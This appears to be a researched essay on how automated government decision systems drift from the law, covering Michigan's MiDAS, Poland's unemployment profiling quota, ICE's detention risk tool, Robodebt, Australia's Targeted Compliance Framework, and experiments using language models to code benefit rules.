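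Citron's figure counts rules, but the harm from each rule depends on how many claimants it affected. A wrong rule for a rare kind of household might affect nobody for years, while an error in the definition of income could affect thousands of people in a month. The count also doesn't identify the step at which each rule went wrong. Escher and colleagues make this point about after-the-fact audits in general, which can reveal a flaw but leave auditors to speculate about its source. Drawing on Citron, they report one contributing cause, which is that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to submit a lower bid.

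### Fraud without intent in Michigan

Michigan law penalised unemployment claimants for fraud only if they had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS, the state's unemployment system, could not observe intent. It looked for mismatches between what claimants and their employers had reported, and sent the letters described earlier, with their ten-day deadline. A mismatch followed by an inadequate reply, or none, was enough for a finding of fraud.

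Both halves of that test are poor evidence of intent. An employer may have made a mistake, or a claimant may have misunderstood a question. People fail to answer letters for many reasons, and some claimants said that MiDAS had sent theirs to online accounts they no longer used. The software treated a missing reply as an admission, much as the city's database treats an empty hardship box as "no".

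The system could also create mismatches by itself. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit against companies that had worked on MiDAS, claimants alleged that the system spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter. Someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and truthfully report no income for the other eight weeks. Averaging would assign $500 to every week, so the claimant would appear to have lied about each of those eight weeks.

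The state's unemployment agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from roughly the first two years of MiDAS.

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70 per cent of the total. The review is better evidence than the 92 per cent success rate on appeal that Well and colleagues report, because it also covered people who never appealed. It covered only accusations, however, so it gives no error rate for unemployment claims as a whole. When staff were involved, the agency was wrong about fraud in more than four cases out of ten, a lower rate than when they were not. This suggests that staff caught some of the errors, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

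In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to settle for $20 million later that year. If all 44,000 people had shared it equally, each would have received about $450 before legal costs.

Michigan replaced a legal concept that requires judgement with a clear-cut test that was harder on the individual, as most of the law students did with "undue hardship". But Michigan also collected penalties from the people it accused, so the need for a rule that could be coded may not fully explain the change.

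### Language models as programmers

Agencies can now ask a language model to write the code. In 2024 and early 2025, researchers at Georgetown University tested this on the rules for SNAP and Medicaid in seven states. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, from the university's Digital Government Hub, reports four experiments, most of which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The project is part of a wider effort to publish official rules in a form that computers can process.

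In one experiment on turning legal text into a specification, researchers wrote a template of SNAP rules by hand and asked GPT-4o to fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Relying on its training alone, the model got none of the income or asset limits right, though it did well on citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. When the researchers gave it relevant passages from the policy manuals, it got nearly every value right. One of the exceptions was how long a household in Georgia stays certified for benefits. The Digital Government Hub traced that error to the document collection, which lacked the right passage, but the model supplied a value anyway.

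This kind of failure is worrying because a wrong value in a neat template looks the same as a right one. The researchers tried working without a template, but gave up because the results depended so heavily on how they phrased the request. A person therefore still had to decide which rules the template would cover, and if they left out a waiver, the result would omit it too, however good the model was.

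Another experiment tested three ways of asking GPT-4o for working eligibility code. A short request produced code that ran unreliably and gave incorrect results. A long, detailed request worked best, but the code's results were only partly correct. In the third version, the model summarised the policy, turned the summary into a pseudocode outline and wrote a program from the outline, but the program did not run. The Digital Government Hub explains that errors carried over from each step to the next. The same thing happened to the mixed teams in the bankruptcy experiment.

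GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models write much better code, so an agency can no longer learn much from its failure to produce a program that runs. The newer evidence on policy code is limited but more favourable. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a pipeline in which models turn policy documents into machine-readable rules, and finds that the rules align closely with human-made ones. It also warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language can result in rules that are incomplete, or plausible but wrong. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports five runs in which a model drafted a rule from a single policy sentence. In all five, the final rule passed six test cases the model had not seen, three at the first attempt and two after one repair.

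The repairs in those two runs fixed a syntax error, which is a mistake in the grammar of the programming language. Software detects such errors automatically, and models correct them more often when the error message names the fix. In a larger trial on 12 policies, *Hybrid AI Patterns* found that such messages raised successful repairs from 8 in 15 to 14 in 15. No error message appears when a rule is valid code but misstates the law. Test cases can catch that mistake, but only if whoever wrote them understood the policy better than the model did. Translating a manual of several thousand pages into code is also much harder than translating one sentence.

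People who check a model's work can miss errors too. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small test in which an early-2024 version of ChatGPT translated four legal statements into code. The researcher who judged the results had developed the coding framework with the model's help, and overlooked three of the failures until writing the paper.

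Using another model as the reviewer does not reliably solve this. *Hybrid AI Patterns* also compared model reviews with static checks, which are conventional programs that analyse code without running it. The test material contained planted faults, including rules that no case could reach, like the city's hardship check. In sets of 64 rules, the models found the unreachable rule only two or three times out of ten. The static checks found every planted structural fault in rule sets of every size. They would also find the city's unreachable hardship check, but not the missing rebate exclusion, because a program without that exclusion is still well formed.

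## When do officials build an unannounced policy into the system?

Officials can put a rule into software that the published policy does not contain, or keep one there after lawyers have questioned it. Poland's labour ministry did this when it sorted unemployed people into groups, and US immigration officials did it when they changed a tool that advises on detention. Internal documents record both decisions. By contrast, the students and contractors who wrote faulty programs for bankruptcy and benefits mostly misread rules they were trying to follow. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly claimed welfare debts from hundreds of thousands of people, is harder to classify because some officials may at first have believed it was lawful.

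### A quota in the Polish formula

When Poland's labour ministry began work on its profiling system in 2012, unemployment stood at 13.4 per cent and money for training and subsidised jobs was short. In 2011 fewer than 13 per cent of registered unemployed people had received such help. About 90 per cent of the registered unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority, so in practice local jobcentres chose whom to help. The jobcentres belonged to local government, so the ministry could not give them orders, but it could propose legislation and build their software.

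A 2014 statute created three "profiles of assistance". People in profile I got help finding vacancies and sometimes a little more. Those in profile II could apply for the full range of programmes, but could lose their entitlements if they did not cooperate. Those in profile III could not use the regular programmes, and the special programmes still open to them hardly existed. Under the statute, help should be appropriate to each person's needs. A regulation listed 15 factors for jobcentres to consider, such as "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", but did not specify how to weight them.

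The software assigned the profiles in four steps:

1. It collected answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from existing records. A caseworker chose the other 16 from fixed lists while interviewing the person.
2. It gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points. More points meant that the person would be harder to place in a job.
3. It added the points into two totals, one for how far the person was from the labour market and one for how ready they were to take a job, and multiplied them by coefficients.
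4. It compared the result with fixed cut-offs and recommended a profile.

A caseworker could choose a different profile but had to justify it, and this happened in fewer than 4 per cent of cases.

Some of the questions departed from the law. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, but the software accepted only one main reason, and treated an interest in benefits or health insurance as a sign of low employability. Another question asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. Willingness to "undertake work without a contract" counted in their favour, although the Labour Code requires a written contract. So did willingness to move house or work abroad, which the law did not require. A committee could have written these answers carelessly, without checking them against employment law.

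The cut-offs were deliberate. An internal ministry report from 2013 said that the three groups should be "as close as possible to a 20–60–20 ratio", for practical, economic and strategic reasons. The team tried different versions of the formula on pilot data until one produced roughly that split. Nobody analysed what people in each group needed, or estimated their chances of finding work.

In a hypothetical pilot of 100 people, with a single score instead of two, the ministry would put the 20 people with the highest scores in profile III. A woman with the 18th-highest score would be among them and could not get training. If the ministry then changed the proportions to 15–70–15, as it did in 2015, only the top 15 would be in profile III, and she would move to profile II with the same answers and the same needs. The ministry estimated that its actual adjustment would reclassify more than 10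 per cent of the unemployed, or "hundreds of thousands of people". It did not tell parliament or the public about either set of proportions.

The order of events also rules out a simple mistranslation.

| Date | Formula | Law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | Work begins | |
| January 2013 | First version, with questions and scores | |
| July 2013 | Pilot begins in 24 jobcentres | Ministry publishes the draft statute |
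| December 2013 | Final version, tuned to 20–60–20 | Ministry publishes the draft regulation |
| March 2014 | | Parliament passes the statute |
| May 2014 | | Minister issues the regulation |
| 2015 | Ministry retunes it to 15–70–15 | |

There was no statute when the team wrote the first scores, so the team could not have misread it. One member recalled working "a bit in the dark" because even the outline of the law was secret. The questionnaire probably shaped the 15 factors in the regulation, rather than the other way round.

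Bovens and Zouridis expected programmers and other technical staff to gain power in such projects. In Poland, ministry officials and staff from eight jobcentres wrote the questions and settled the first scores by discussion. A statistician joined later and was told to improve the questionnaire and reach the chosen proportions. Researchers who read the ministry's internal reports and interviewed 12 participants concluded that the ministry, more than the technical staff, had made the important choices, and that jobcentre staff had played a smaller part.

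The officials had serious reasons. They could not help everyone, and a single formula reduced the differences between jobcentres, which had each applied their own criteria. Many officials believed that people were registering only to get free public health insurance. The ministry had tried to separate the insurance from registration, but the finance ministry did not agree. One participant described profiling as a way to improve a system that worked badly because of the statute.

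These are good arguments for a reform, and parliament could have debated them, but they do not justify keeping the quota secret. The ministry said that claimants would manipulate their answers if they knew the formula, which is plausible for the points attached to each answer. But knowing that 20 per cent of people would be placed in profile III would not have helped anyone to cheat.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog group, obtained the questionnaire and scoring after an administrative court held in 2016 that the formula was public information. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling provisions because the list of personal data involved was in the regulation when it should have been in the statute. The government withdrew the system in 2019. Parliament could have met the tribunal's main objection by moving the list into the statute, without removing the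 quota.

### An American tool that stopped recommending release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and detains people whom the United States wants to deport. Federal law requires it to detain some of them. ICE may release others, with or without bond, while their cases proceed, if they show that they are not dangerous and are likely to attend their hearings. It must consider each of these people individually.

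Since 2013, its officers have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment. It combines database records with interview answers to rate a person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It could originally recommend release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or a decision by a supervisor. An officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

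ICE removed two of those recommendations. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) dates the end of bond recommendations to February 2015, under President Obama. ICE removed the release recommendation in June 2017, under President Trump. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

The 2017 change was deliberate. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020) quotes an email of 6 June 2017 in which ICE told its field offices that the tool's recommendations would "now be compliant" with new executive orders. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, later gave reporters the same reason, according to Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*. But ICE had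 not announced the change to the public, a complaint the New York Civil Liberties Union made when it sued for the records in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

ICE also seems to have changed the scores. Belsher and colleagues, who represented detainees, compared the points for entering the country unlawfully before and after June 2017.

| Date of entry | Points before | Points after |
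|---|---|---|
| After 2014 | 14 | 14 |
| Before 2014 | 0 | 14 |
| Unknown | 1 | 14 |

A total of 10 points puts someone in the high-risk group. A man who crossed the border in 1995 and had no other points could have gone from zero points to high risk overnight. An officer who had used the old version might notice that the tool had stopped recommending release. But a higher score is harder to question, because it looks like a fact about the man rather than a decision by ICE.

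An ICE spokesman responded that staff could still override the tool, according to a Reuters report quoted in Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018). The executive order behind the change was also public and called for an end to what it termed "catch and release", according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). If officers had kept deciding as before, the change would have made little difference to detainees.

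*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) tested this by comparing decisions before and after 5 June 2017. People arrested shortly before that date were probably much like those arrested shortly after it, so a sudden change in the results is evidence of the software's effect. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10 per cent of decisions to about 5 per cent. Officers had rejected the tool's release recommendations more than half the time, but they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. When they did, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the missing recommendation.

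The fall in New York looks much larger. *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020) gives figures that Hausman prepared for detainees suing ICE.

| Outcome in New York | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, all cases | 16% | under 2% |
| Bond set, all cases | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Released, low danger and low flight risk | 40% | 3% |
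| Bond set, low danger and low flight risk | 7% | 1% |

The 2017 change did not cause all of this. The earlier period includes 2013 and 2014, when the tool could still recommend bond. Koulish and Evans found that, among New Yorkers whom ICE was free to release, the share detained without bond rose from 60 per cent in 2014 to 92 per cent in 2015 and 98 per cent by 2018. Most of the fall in releases therefore came under Obama, around the time of the earlier software change.

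New York supervisors had also begun to reject the tool's advice before June 2017. Koulish and Evans report that the rate of disagreement over people who posed a low risk to public safety rose from about 15 per cent in February 2017 to almost 40 per cent in May. They argue that ICE then altered the tool to suit its staff. If they are right, the software made permanent a policy that had started in the field office. After the change, officers had to give a reason for disagreeing with the tool when they wanted to release a low-risk person, whereas before they had to give one when they wanted to detain that person.

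The rise in detentions is weaker evidence, because ICE was also arresting many more people with no criminal history. The number of such people it booked into detention tripled in 2017, to more than 43,000. Above the Law attributes the rise to the software, but the number would have risen even with the old tool.

In *Velesaca v. Decker*, which began in February 2020, the detainees said that ICE's New York office had a "No-Release Policy". ICE denied that the policy existed. A deputy director of the office swore that officers considered each person individually, and pointed out that 2,108 of 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending charges. That proportion could explain a low release rate, but Judge Hellerstein noted that ICE had not shown that it changed around 2017, so it could not explain why the rate suddenly fell.

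In March 2020 Hellerstein ordered the New York office not to apply any practice stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017. In this preliminary ruling, he found that the detainees were likely to prove that the policy existed, and ICE never argued that such a policy would be lawful. Because of the date he chose, the order did not require ICE to restore the bond recommendations it had removed in 2015.

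The order changed little. An ICE witness testified in November 2020 that the office still used the altered tool and had added only a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons. The parties settled in 2022, and ICE agreed to consider release in every case the settlement covered. In August 2025 Hellerstein found that ICE was violating the settlement. Newsday reported that the office released 0.8 per cent of people and set bond for 0.4 per cent between March 2022 and February 2025. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the practice outlasted the administration that removed the release recommendation.

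Hellerstein told ICE to work out a compliance plan with the detainees' lawyers. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, the order also extends court monitoring by one day for each day ICE fails to comply.

### Robodebt and the averaged income

From 2016 to 2020, the Australian government used an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to find and recover welfare overpayments. According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, it was meant to save A$4.77 billion. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for a longer period. Where the welfare agency had no better information, the system spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

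Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit, earning nothing. They report all of this truthfully. Their yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging it over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each. Assume a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
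|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the system would claim A$5,200 from a person who owed nothing. Averaging is accurate when a person's pay is steady all year. But people who need benefits for part of a year have often lost a job or work irregular hours, so the method was least reliable for the people it was used on.

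The procedure made these mistakes hard to correct. Moynihan describes letters that gave neither the period of the supposed overpayment nor a phone number. They directed people to a website with a long legal document, where clicking "Next" at the end meant accepting the debt. If someone did not respond after several notices, the government registered the debt, took any tax refund and passed the remaining debt to private collectors. Claimants who sued over Michigan's MiDAS system said it had also averaged people's wages and counted a failure to respond against them.

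In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services raised its central problem, advising that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention a need to change the law.

The government kept the scheme running despite further warnings after it began. In early 2016, compliance officers told their managers that it was raising debts without proof. That December, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, asked the government to suspend it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, the Senate held two inquiries, and members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals questioned whether the debts were lawful.

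In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court declared that the government had no proper basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, because averaged income could not show that she owed the money. The government consented to the orders, so the judge did not have to settle a contested argument. The orders covered only Amato's debt, but the same reasoning applied to every other debt based on averaging alone.

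A class action led to a 2020 settlement that Moynihan puts at A$1.8 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and A$112 million was compensation. Nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that the cabinet had been given a misleading account of it. Claimants used the commission's evidence about what officials had known to reopen the class action, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

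Ministers and officials defended averaging as a long-standing practice. Staff had used it before 2016, but usually as a last resort, after trying to get payslips from the employer. Robodebt removed most of that checking and applied the method to far more people. Officials could also argue that governments have a duty to recover real overpayments, and that recipients had a chance to correct their income online.

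Moynihan's account of the department suggests a less deliberate choice than the Polish quota. Managers measured success by gross savings. Senior officials felt pressure to "just get it done" and set their concerns aside. Many of them may never have decided to break the law, but they carried on without settling a legal question their own department had raised.

### How to tell a choice from an error

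The city in the earlier example refuses some people because its software counts rent rebates as income. An examiner who finds the fault wants to know whether somebody intended it. This table shows what the examiner might discover.

| Evidence | Suggests an error | Suggests a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The specification simply omits the rebate exclusion | A budget memo estimates the savings from counting rebates |
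| Timing | The fault dates from the first version of the code | Somebody adds the rule a week after the council votes to keep the exclusion |
| Who benefits | Other faults in the code cost the city money | Every fault saves the city money |
| Response to warnings | The city fixes the code and repays people | Managers are told about the fault and leave it in place |

Documents are usually the best evidence of an unannounced policy, but their absence is only weak evidence that there was no policy, because officials who know that a rule is legally doubtful have good reason not to write it down. ICE had to tell its field offices about the new version of the tool, so there was an email recording the change. The Polish quota became known only because researchers obtained internal reports.

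Timing alone can mislead. A fault that appears just after a new minister takes office may come from a software update that had been planned for a year. The Polish sequence is more convincing because the ministry finished its formula before there was a law, then changed the proportions while the law stayed the same.

Who benefits is the weakest of the four signs, because a rule can be too strict even when no one has money at stake, as in the bankruptcy experiment. An honest mistake that saves money can also last for years, because officials have less reason to look for it.

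How officials respond to warnings matters most when a fault may have begun as a mistake. An error becomes a choice once someone who could stop the system understands the problem and lets it continue. A complaint from one claimant may not be enough, since agencies also receive complaints about lawful decisions. Written advice from the department's own lawyers is much harder to dismiss. The 2014 advice therefore counts heavily against those who read it, but not against a junior officer who was never shown it.

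The remedy depends on whether officials wanted the rule. If nobody wanted the city's rebate rule, a programmer can correct it in an afternoon. If the budget office did want it, the office may continue the policy another way after the code is corrected, as ICE did in New York when it added a worksheet and went on detaining almost everyone.

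## How do systems fall out of step after launch?

A decision system can begin to depart from official policy without any change to its code. This happened to Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise unemployed people for missing appointments and other compulsory tasks. On 8 April 2022, an amendment changed "must" to "may" in the law on cancelling their payments, but the software went on cancelling payments automatically until July 2024. Two investigations have since traced what went wrong in both the law-making and the code.

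### The third failure

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy and runs the framework's main software, while Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on the heavier penalties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the penalties build up. A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, they enter the "Penalty Zone" if two reviews find them capable of meeting the requirements. In that zone, they lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether, waits four weeks and has to apply again. At the lowest standard rate in 2025, four weeks' payment came to about A$1,430.

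Before the amendment, a Services Australia officer decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. If the person had none, the statute required cancellation. Nothing was left to decide once the officer had recorded the failure, so the software cancelled the payment immediately. The amendment added a decision, but the software had no step for it.

| Step at the third failure | Law before 8 April 2022 | Law from 8 April 2022 | Software throughout |
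|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a reasonable excuse? | Officer decides | Officer decides | Waits for the officer's answer |
| Is cancellation the right response? | No such step | Officer decides | No such step |
| Cancellation | Must follow if there is no excuse | May follow if there is no excuse | Follows as soon as the officer records the failure |

In the notation used earlier, P(x) for a person without an excuse grew from {cancel} to {cancel, do not cancel}, while S(x) remained "cancel". The departure was therefore procedural, and it occurred in every such case. Comparing the results with the law would not have revealed it. Neither would a regression test, which reruns stored cases after a change to see whether any results differ, and nobody had a reason to run one because the code had not changed.

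The Commonwealth Ombudsman counts 964 people who lost their payments in this way. Nobody can say how many would have kept them if an officer had considered their cases. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. An officer could reasonably have decided that such a person should not lose a month's income.

Officers did not consider the new question outside the system either, because nobody had told them to. The agencies revised one legal instrument made under the Act but did not update their procedures, guidance or code.

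### An amendment that was meant to change nothing

The department did not intend the new word to change anything. Services Australia already restored payments immediately when someone gave a reasonable excuse shortly after a cancellation, and the amendment was supposed to give that practice better support in law. In February 2025 the department was still telling the Ombudsman that the change was meant to "better reflect existing practice and procedures".

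The new wording gave officials much more discretion than they used in practice. According to the explanatory memorandum, they could decline to cancel wherever the penalty would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response". The statute set no limits on when they could use this power. As a result, the change made the agencies' practice unlawful, although it was intended to bring the law closer to that practice.

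The department could have foreseen this problem if its policy team and lawyers had checked what each other knew. The policy team knew that the software cancelled payments automatically, and thought the lawyers knew it too. The lawyers thought the policy team understood what the amendments would mean. The department later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". That was what the lawyers had intended, but the system was cancelling payments automatically.

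In April 2021 the department sent Services Australia a draft of the bill and said it did not want policies or processes to change. Services Australia replied on 23 April, asking for more detail on the removal of "must" and saying it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met on 27 April. Afterwards the department wrote that the bill would support existing processes, that it understood Services Australia had found no impacts, and that they could look again if any emerged. Services Australia raised nothing further. It could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had satisfied itself, although it said both agencies had understood the change in the same way.

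The Commonwealth Ombudsman partly attributes this to haste, since the agencies had about a month to deal with a large bill in which the amendment was a small item. Haste is a fair explanation for April 2021, but not for the period after the government introduced the bill on 27 May. The amendment took effect more than ten months later, and neither agency returned to the question in that time.

Each agency also had quality checks, but none of them could have caught the fault. The department tested new software releases against its business rules, but it could not satisfy the Ombudsman that it tested them against the legislation. Services Australia checked for decisions without legal support, but its staff assumed that automatic cancellations had it, so the checkers had no reason to pick these cases out. A separate team investigated serious harm to customers, but it looked for signs of poor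 administration, and a cancellation that followed the usual procedure showed none.

This resembles the bankruptcy experiment, where programmers treated a faulty outline as final and checked their work against it. But the rule the Australian agencies started from was correct when they adopted it and worked lawfully for nearly four years, which probably made it harder to doubt than a new rule.

### Ten months from warning to pause

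In September 2023, outside lawyers advising the department on something else happened to point out that the cancellations might be unlawful. By then the fault had been running for 17 months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem |
| About six weeks later | The department formally asks for advice |
| March 2024 | The department receives draft advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The department's secretary pauses these cancellations, without a public announcement |
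| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | The department briefs the Ombudsman |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman finds it unclear whether the department should have stopped cancelling payments at the first warning, in September 2023, because there was then only a risk that the decisions were unlawful. The draft advice of March 2024 made that risk close to a certainty, and the Ombudsman concludes that the department then had enough to act on. Instead it "chose to continue the status quo" and left claimants to bear the consequences. Continuing to cancel payments in the last four months before the pause is therefore much harder to excuse than doing so in the first 17 months after the amendment.

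On 24 September 2024 the department's secretary also paused cancellations under another section of the Act, which applied to people who had not got back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The software still cancelled the payments of 45 people under that section from October to December, none of whom were among the 964. An order to stop is also a change of policy, and it has no effect on an automated step until somebody changes the code or disconnects the step.

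The cancellations that followed a third failure have not resumed. In August 2026 Simon Duggan, the current secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expected them to return in the first quarter of 2027, with people involved in key parts of the decision. By then, a change of one word will have kept this penalty out of use for at least two and a half years. The department restarted two other parts of the framework on 26 October 2026. It is also inviting claims for compensation and drafting safeguards for its use of technology.

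### Rules that nobody could trace

In December 2024 the department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the framework's software followed law and policy. The first version of its review, dated 4 July 2025, contained false references to academic work. Deloitte (2025) told the finance department in a letter that staff had used AI tools to complete and format the citations, and to shorten a summary of *Amato*, a court case about Robodebt debts. Staff who checked the output missed some errors. Deloitte (2025) later apologised to the employment department and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes.

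The corrected version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), dated 26 September 2025, leaves the findings unchanged. It still has an error in its timeline, which shows the 2022 amendment taking effect in July 2021. But the main findings rest on interviews, internal documents and the code, and the department has accepted that it did not translate the law properly into its software. The findings are also consistent with those of the Ombudsman, who drew on the agencies' answers and emails.

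Deloitte's central complaint is a lack of traceability, meaning a recorded link from each business rule to the text that authorises it. The department supplied documents that listed over 370 rules but did not consistently connect them to legislation or policy. The lists also mixed rules that decided whether a person had met their obligations with rules that had accumulated over the years to keep the software running. Deloitte tested 368 of the rules by comparing them with the law and the code.

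| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met: clear basis in law or policy, and coded as specified | 83 | 23% |
| Partially met | 192 | 52% |
| Not met | 62 | 17% |
| No evidence either way | 31 | 8% |

Deloitte put a rule in the "not met" group either because it had no support in law or policy or because the reviewers could not find it in the code, so the 62 rules are not necessarily all unlawful. In the first case the software does something the law does not call for, and in the second it may fail to do something the law requires. A rule with no legal basis may be harmless if it only keeps the software running. Deloitte also warns that the matching was subjective, because the documents that should have settled it did not exist. The reviewers used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to help judge whether the code could be matched to its requirements.

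The table is better evidence of what the department knew than of whether its decisions were legal. For more than three-quarters of the rules, an outside team with access to the code and the staff could not fully trace how the law had been turned into software. Officials had the same difficulty with individual cases. They had to work backwards from the code and a person's records to find out why the system had penalised that person.

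Deloitte found no records of people exercising the discretion that the law gave them. This is weaker independent confirmation of the Ombudsman's findings than it appears. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), the review covered neither Services Australia's systems nor human decision-making, and the officers who recorded the failures worked for Services Australia.

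### The repair that caused a fault

The framework had other problems besides the amendment. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the department's own checks found three sets of software faults that had caused at least 1,326 people to be wrongly penalised.

| When the checks found it | What the software did | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Two faults kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long | 1,165 |
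| February 2024 | After a repair to those faults, it failed to release people whose demerits had been removed | 73 |
| May 2024 | It moved people into the Penalty Zone before their capability assessment was complete | 88 |

A person should leave the Penalty Zone after meeting every requirement for three months. Suppose a woman does this by the end of March, but the first fault causes the software to keep her in the zone until May. If she misses an appointment in April, she loses a week's payment when she should receive a single demerit.

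Repairs that the department released in August and September 2023 created the fault found the following February. The fault led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people, so some lost money more than once. Deloitte found no evidence that the technical staff could have foreseen this, because nobody had a full description of how the system's parts depended on each other.

The two investigations disagree about when the earlier faults arose and when they were discovered. Deloitte traces the faults found in July 2023 and May 2024 to the original 2018 design and says they went undetected for over five years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman agrees about the May 2024 fault. But it says the department's IT staff identified the first of the two Penalty Zone faults in April 2020, and that the second appeared only after a policy change in December 2020. By its account, the discovery in July 2023 was that these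 two faults were causing wrongful penalties.

If the Ombudsman's dates are right, somebody in the department knew about a fault for more than three years before it was repaired. Better tests would not have helped much, because the fault had already been found. The information never reached anyone who connected it with people's payments and had the authority to order a repair. The dates also affect which faults count as drift. Faults built into the 2018 design were launch faults, however late they were discovered. The repair fault and, on the Ombudsman's account, the second Penalty Zone fault arose from later changes.

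Deloitte compares the 1,326 people with a caseload of about 640,000 a month and calculates an error rate below 0.01 per cent. It contrasts this with error rates of 5 to 6.5 per cent for people who process data by hand, and concludes that the detected errors did not justify suspending the whole framework. The comparison makes the software look better than it should, because the low rate depends on counting each person again every month. That gives more than 38 million cases over five years, most of them people the software had no reason to penalise. The faults could only harm people who were in the Penalty Zone or about to enter it. The error count also includes only detected errors, and the system's own staff doubted that they had found them all.

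Deloitte's figure also leaves out the 964 unlawful cancellations. None of the people whose payments the system cancelled after a third failure between April 2022 and July 2024 received the judgement the law required. A minister who saw only Deloitte's figure for the same software would have had little reason to worry.

### How drift builds up

The most direct cause of drift is an amendment that is never written into the code. This happens outside Australia too. The U.S. Digital Service's *Policy implementation challenges*, which advises American states on renewing Medicaid coverage, warns that states do not always update their code when policy changes. People can then wrongly fail the automatic check that should have renewed their health insurance.

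Programmers can miss a change to a figure, and a change to a rule's wording can be even easier to miss. Suppose the city from the earlier examples raises its income limit from 1,500 to 1,600, and the old figure appears in five places, including the decision rule, the online calculator and the refusal letter. If a programmer has a 95 per cent chance of updating each one, independently of the rest, the chance of updating all five is about 77 per cent. The programmer can search the code for "1,500", but if the council instead changes "shall refuse" to "may refuse", there is no figure to search for. The system then needs a new step, perhaps with a new screen and some officers to use it, and the existing code will keep running without showing an error in the meantime.

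That may be why the Australian agencies overlooked the 2022 amendment. They asked whether their processes needed to change. The lawyers knew what the new word meant in law and the policy team knew that the software did not allow for it, but the person answering had to know both.

Emergency fixes make later amendments harder. The framework's software had a rules engine, a component that holds business rules in one place so that staff can change them without rewriting the program. Technical staff were short of time and money, and often bypassed it by writing new conditions directly into the code (hard coding). Deloitte was told that known defects got the lowest priority unless they directly affected payments. A quick fix can be sensible at the time, particularly if people are losing money while they wait for a better one.

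A workaround for bad data can cause errors once the data are corrected. Suppose the city's software wrongly counts rent rebates as income for tenants of one housing association, whose data arrive in an odd format. A programmer adds a line that subtracts 200, the usual rebate, from those tenants' incomes, and the refusals stop. Two years later the association corrects its data, but the line still subtracts 200, so tenants who earn up to 1,700 receive an allowance meant for people who earn no more than 1,500. Neither the policy nor the code has changed since the repair. An auditor who read only the rules engine would miss the error, because the limit there is correct.

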